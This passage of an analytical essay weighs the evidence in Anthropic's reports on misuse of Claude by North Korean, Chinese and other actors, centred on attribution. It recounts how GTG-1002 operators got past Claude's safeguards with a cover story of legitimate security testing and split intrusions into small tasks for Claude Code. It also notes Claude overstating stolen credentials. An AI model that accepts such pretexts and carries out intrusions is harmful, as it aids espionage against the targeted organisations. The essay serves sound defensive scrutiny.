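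Geoff White told the BBC that the workers are often "sealed off from the outside world, culturally and technically", and that AI can help them overcome those barriers and get a job. His explanation doesn't require the workers to be incompetent, because a good programmer can still be puzzled by a colleague's message about a picnic. Microsoft's later study, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), says that AI helps the workers communicate and meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains", which is a more modest claim than Anthropic's and fits the evidence better.

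Anthropic may also have seen an unrepresentative group, because it began with accounts connected to workers who had already been exposed. "We're only really catching the dumb ones," Rob Schuett of DTEX told CyberScoop, referring to workers who make security mistakes. Those workers may also be less skilled. Anthropic's evidence makes it believable that many of these users relied heavily on Claude, but it doesn't establish that North Korea's remote workers in general can't write basic code.

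### Accounts that never sent a prompt

In the campaign that security companies call "Contagious Interview", North Koreans pose as employers instead of employees. They approach software developers with fake job offers and give them coding tests that contain malware. Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* describes three fake cryptocurrency companies that the North Koreans set up, with AI-generated profiles of fake employees.

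On 22 October 2024, somebody connected with the campaign opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic writes in its summary that it "immediately detected and banned" the actor before the accounts sent any prompts. But further down, it says that its automated system banned two of the accounts and that the actor then abandoned the other two without using them.

Anthropic had no conversations to read, so it based the attribution on the actor's use of internet addresses and domains that Google and Silent Push had reported as part of the campaign. Such a match is strong evidence if the group controlled the server at the time, but weaker if the address belonged to a VPN with many customers. Anthropic does not say which addresses matched. It also does not say whether its system recognised them in October 2024 or its analysts made the connection later. If the analysts made it later, the system may have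 banned the accounts for some other suspicious feature, without linking them to North Korea.

Outsiders can check more here than in most of Anthropic's cases because they can examine the work of Google and Silent Push. But they have to rely on Anthropic's claim that the Claude accounts used the same infrastructure.

Anthropic is guessing at the group's purpose and acknowledges this, writing that the actors "may have intended" to improve their malware, write convincing coding tests or create phishing messages. Anthropic includes OtterCookie in its list of malware, but later says that the campaign has "since developed" it. If OtterCookie came later, the list reflects what Anthropic knew about the campaign in August 2025 and isn't a reliable guide to what somebody planned to do with Claude ten months earlier.

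The guess about malware was still reasonable. In 2026, Microsoft published part of an OtterCookie sample from a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet. The code contained green tick emojis and conversational comments, which Microsoft considers signs of AI assistance, though it doesn't say which model the group used. If these were the same people who lost access to Claude, the loss did not stop them from using AI.

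Anthropic also uses other companies' names for the group, including CrowdStrike's "Famous Chollima". That name is somewhat ambiguous because CrowdStrike also uses it for fraudulent employees. According to CyberScoop, nearly 40% of the Famous Chollima incidents that CrowdStrike handled in one year involved insiders. Microsoft has separate labels for several North Korean groups that seek jobs in this way. The same name in two reports therefore may not refer to the same people.

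### The targets in Vietnam

Anthropic found the Vietnamese case through its own "ad hoc threat hunting". Over nine months, the actor used Claude to write tools for scanning Vietnamese internet addresses and breaking into websites, to improve password-cracking, and to plan how to move through networks. Anthropic says the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data. The count indicates how much of the operation involved Claude, but it doesn't help identify the actor, because an ordinary criminal can use most of the same tactics.

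In the report, Anthropic says the actor "appears to have compromised" large telephone and internet companies in Vietnam, government databases and farm management systems. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions only "an attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure. It does not explain the difference, name any victims or describe what the actor took. It says it added monitoring and informed the authorities but, unlike in the North Korean cases, does not mention banning anyone.

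Anthropic uses the heading "Chinese threat actor" in the report, but writes more cautiously in the text below it that the actor showed "characteristics consistent with Chinese APT operations". APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled, long-running hacking group, usually tied to a state. Anthropic cites the actor's tradecraft, language and choice of targets as evidence.

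Tradecraft, an attacker's working methods, can be strong evidence when a group uses private malware or has an unusual habit that investigators have seen before, but Anthropic doesn't say which methods it recognised. The tools it names include Hydra and hashcat, password-cracking programs that anyone can download. Claude wrote some of the custom tools, so their style is also little help in identifying the attacker.

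The actor mostly wrote in Chinese and asked Claude to do the same. As with GTG-2002's request for Russian, this is better evidence of what the actor can read than of where they live, because many people in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere speak Chinese. Anthropic quotes one request, 中文交流, which looks the same in the simplified script of mainland China and the traditional script of Taiwan. Even if the actor lives in mainland China, they may be working for themselves rather than for the government.

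Anthropic says the targets matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia, but those interests are broad enough to fit almost any important target in the region. Chinese intelligence would certainly want access to Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases, as would other governments and criminals who sell personal data. The nine months spent on one country are more informative, since a criminal looking for money would probably have gone wherever the defences were weakest. Anthropic also reports no ransom demand or sale of data.

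Together, the three clues make Chinese espionage more likely than any one does alone. A Chinese-speaking criminal might attack a Vietnamese telephone company, but would be less likely to concentrate on Vietnam for nine months without a visible attempt to make money. The clues still don't show whether the attacker was an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a freelancer hoping to sell what they found, because all three might write in Chinese, use the same tools and choose the same targets. To show that the state directed the work, Anthropic would need something like instructions from an official, a payment, or a server that investigators had already tied to a particular government unit.

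In September 2026, Anthropic described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted foreign governments and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency. Anthropic found that they probably lived in Changsha and that two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Without these details, they would have looked much like the actor in Vietnam. Anthropic called their work espionage but named no government sponsor. Because the actor in Vietnam has no GTG number, readers can't tell whether Anthropic has written about the same people since.

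Neither Vietnam nor China appears to have commented publicly on the Vietnamese case, and no security company seems to have confirmed it. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) mentions the claim and notes that China has repeatedly criticised accusations of hacking, but that criticism is general and does not respond to this evidence. Vietnamese companies would be better placed to check the claim, since they could search their own records for traces of the actor, but Anthropic published no indicators to search for. It also has not said whether the authorities it informed included Vietnam's.

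## The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report, and what Anthropic published next

In August 2025 Anthropic had called the actor in Vietnam "consistent with" Chinese hacking groups. On 13 November it was much firmer about a different operation, which it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

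The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many instances of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. A person chose each target, and Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it took. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security software.

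Some critics doubted that Claude had done as much as Anthropic said, and others doubted the evidence about who was behind the campaign. These claims are separate, so Anthropic could be right that China was behind the campaign and wrong that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, or the reverse.

### How much Claude did by itself

The percentage depends on what Anthropic counted. The report gives it as a share of "tactical work", estimated from the pace and volume of requests, while Anthropic's blog post of the same title gives it as a share of "the campaign". Neither definition seems to include building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called that the hardest part and "human intensive". He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people,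 but said Anthropic had not called it fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends only two to ten minutes reviewing the results, but that review includes the decision to attack. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

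The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one error in its blog post, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Anthropic roughly estimated that people intervened at four to six critical decisions per campaign, but it published no prompts, code or failed attempts. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, was not surprised that a coding agent could do much of the work but was more doubtful that it had done so reliably. Murray suggested that Claude's false claims might explain why so few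 of the intrusions succeeded.

These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% figure as a rough estimate. They don't make it less likely that a Chinese state group was responsible, and the human work that went into the framework fits an organised team quite well.

### The wording of the attribution

In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the operation was "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group", without giving a confidence level or reasons. Anthropic was more careful in the blog post, where it described the attacker as one "whom we assess with high confidence was a Chinese state-sponsored group".

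The blog post's "high confidence" is a weaker claim than the sentence in the full report, because it marks the Chinese state's involvement as a judgement that could be wrong, while the report presents it as a fact. The blog post gives no reasons for the judgement either.

The wording shifted again on 17 December, when Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress. In the hearing transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham says in his spoken testimony that a group "sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party" conducted the campaign. In his written testimony, he expresses "high confidence", but when he gives the reasons, he describes the group only as "affiliated with" the party. A contractor could be affiliated with the party without having received orders or money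 for this operation.

Other accounts mostly repeated the strongest version of the claims. The House Committee on Homeland Security called the case a "Partially Autonomous PRC Cyber Operation" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, described the Chinese role as something that "actually happened" and counted about 30 American targets, although Graham's written testimony refers to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which confuses the organisations targeted with the handful that were breached.

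### What the clues prove

When the BBC published *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Anthropic had not explained how it connected the hackers to the Chinese government. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons, and Graham added a few details at the hearing.

The most important evidence is infrastructure. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Graham said that the group reached its Claude accounts through a "sophisticated obfuscation infrastructure" that it controlled. As with the unused North Korean accounts, such a match is stronger if one group controlled the servers than if several shared them. It would be weaker still if the groups only hid their traffic in similar ways. Anthropic has not said which of these it found.

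The choice of targets is weaker evidence. Klein said the targets strongly matched what the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. But as in the Vietnam case, other governments and criminals might have wanted the same data. Anthropic named no targets, so outsiders cannot judge whether the full list points more clearly to China than the categories do.

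Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that it observed lunch breaks. This schedule suggests professionals rather than hobbyists, but it doesn't point to a particular employer, since private contractors also keep office hours, and Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone. A patient group could also fake the schedule. And if Claude did most of the work, the pattern must come from the fairly small share of activity that required a person.

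Inactivity on a Chinese public holiday would be better evidence of the group's country than its office hours are. Klein said the group appeared inactive during one such holiday, but neither Klein nor Graham named it. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts. China's long National Day holiday did not start until 1 October. The group may have been inactive during earlier preparation or after the first bans, but a date would have let readers check.

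Anthropic also wrote that the group seemed to pass its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. That suggests a larger organisation, although criminals also sell access to each other. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose. Outsiders can judge that evidence only by how much they trust Anthropic in general.

If Anthropic has described the clues accurately, a professional team in China is the most likely explanation. The claim of state sponsorship depends mainly on the infrastructure, about which Anthropic has published almost nothing. Its investigators may have seen enough to justify "high confidence", but the public evidence supports something closer to moderate confidence.

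### Would a Chinese state group use Claude?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use an American company's model, where investigators were likely to notice it. The security researcher known as the Grugq also drily asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

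Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington, but she did not conclude that somebody else was responsible. Her suggestion fits badly with their efforts to hide their connections and deceive Claude. Graham's simpler explanation is that Claude was probably the better tool for coding and for working on its own.

Other cases also show that using an American model is not good evidence against a Chinese state group's involvement. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that used Claude Code to monitor public opinion, and a China-based military researcher who ran a private model on an internal network alongside Claude. Those attributions come from Anthropic too, so they aren't independent support. But Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported in February 2024 that state-affiliated hackers, some of them Chinese, were using OpenAI's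 services.

The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. A government would probably deny such an operation whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

### Commercial and political motives

Several critics thought Anthropic had something to gain. The BBC noted that both AI and security companies have an interest in talking up AI-powered attacks, and that Anthropic proposed that defenders use more AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack. Meta released open models and had its own interest in avoiding regulation.

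Anthropic had a reason to stress China, because it wanted the United States to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, as Graham argued in the same testimony. But the report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, since it showed that hackers had got past Claude's safeguards with a simple cover story. Anthropic's motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

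The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had to retreat from a claim that one of its models could find complex software flaws with very simple prompts, after a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both a flaw and its fix. The episode bears more on Anthropic's claims about what Claude can do than on its claims about who used it.

### Indicators shared in private

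The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already had detections. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. Murray contrasted the report with an advisory on Chinese espionage from CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

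Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI labs, and that Anthropic had notified affected organisations.

Private sharing can stop attacks without showing the attackers which of their servers investigators know about, but it does much less to make the attribution credible. A partner that finds the same servers in its own records might be able to confirm that the campaign happened or link it to a known group, but the public learns this only if the partner says so. No partner appears to have publicly confirmed that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state group.

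In a similar case in October 2025, the security company Volexity did publish indicators for UTA0388, a hacking group that it believed had links to China and used AI. Unlike Anthropic, Volexity could show other defenders traces of the attacks, but had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns.

### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic published far more evidence in its next large report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The report lists internet addresses, domains, fake accounts or Telegram groups for many of the cases, and it also names malware and gives the aliases of some operators.

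The clearest contrast with GTG-1002 is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage case. Anthropic gives one operator's handle, "JackPoterz", and names malware including PowerChrome, WUEngine and DarkSword. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered malware. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

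Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The wording is still cautious, and Anthropic gives no confidence level. But readers can compare its evidence with Microsoft's, which they could not do for GTG-1002. A match would show that the two companies saw the same operation, but not that they independently attributed it to Russia.

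Anthropic was less consistent about criminals it "suspected" of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. The criminals used different tools, and Anthropic connected them by their approaches and objectives, which many extortion groups share. Yet it put ShinyHunters in the heading and dropped "suspected" in some later passages. The details about individuals are more useful, such as those about "frkoo", a French-speaking operator who exposed a server address and several Telegram access tokens and registered a domain that imitated the French national police.

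Anthropic gives confidence levels in several cases outside the hacking chapter, sometimes for separate parts of the same judgement. In one Chinese surveillance case, it had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor. It had low confidence that the person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor and not a state security officer. Separate levels are much more informative than one label for a whole case. Oddly, Anthropic gives no confidence levels for the hacking cases, even though the November dispute started over hacking.

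Anthropic also described a new way for account data to mislead investigators. The Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as its own model's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage. That person had not chosen to use Claude, and the Claude account belonged to somebody else.

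Anthropic's later reporting contains little about the 2025 cases and no new evidence about the November operation. It calls the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and mentions a previously reported group, GTG-10002, which is apparently GTG-1002 with an extra zero. "Suspected" is weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic uses the same word for state-sponsored groups in general, so its confidence may not have changed.

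### Sophistication as evidence

In the September report, Anthropic writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators used to reason that a campaign with custom tools and many simultaneous targets needed a large, skilled team, most likely employed by a state. AI can now do much of that team's work, and anyone can download attack frameworks such as PentAGI.

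One of Anthropic's examples is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who used Claude through stolen access keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, probably more than GTG-1002 did, and built a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement.

That weakens part of the case against China. In November 2025 Anthropic had called GTG-1002 "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", and compared its scale to that of state campaigns. It is unclear how much these judgments influenced the attribution. If they did, Anthropic should now give them less weight, although building such a framework in 2025 was harder than downloading one in 2026. Anthropic had also warned in the November report that less experienced groups could soon run similar attacks. Any overlap with servers from earlier Chinese operations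 would be as strong a piece of evidence as before.

Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes states from criminals better than skill does. But investigators usually have to infer intent from the targets, which can be confusing. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, scanned foreign government networks but concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Seen alone, the scanning would look like state espionage and the intrusions would probably look like crime.

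### How others have used the reports

Early coverage did little to test the September report. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* summarised the surveillance cases and quoted Klein but no outside expert. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists many of Anthropic's GTG numbers. This helps researchers find the reports, but it doesn't mean Fraunhofer has confirmed the attributions.

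In July 2026 there was a separate argument about how Anthropic might recognise Chinese users. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns*, described reports that Claude's prompt instructions contained hidden markers that could link its use to Chinese infrastructure. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam called this an "AI attribution and trust issue" and found the markers unsurprising, but worried about the precedent. Such a marker could help show where a request came from, but not whether a government had ordered it. Nothing connects the markers to the GTG-1002 investigation.

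Academic authors mostly use the reports as evidence that misuse happens. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, draw on reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and write of "presumed state-level actors", which keeps some of the uncertainty about who was responsible. They also argue that AI agents make incidents harder to attribute because the agents' actions are difficult to predict, or to explain afterwards.

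In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) built a test of attacks split into parts, using 24 reported campaigns that included GTG-1002 and GTG-2002. They also graded the evidence that the attackers had used AI. They classed AI use as directly observed in 13 campaigns and unconfirmed in 6. In the other 5, a company had inferred AI use, or it appeared only in malware never seen in a real attack. They count an AI company's own logs as direct observation, which is reasonable for deciding whether somebody used a model, but a campaign can get the top grade even if nobody knows who the attacker was.
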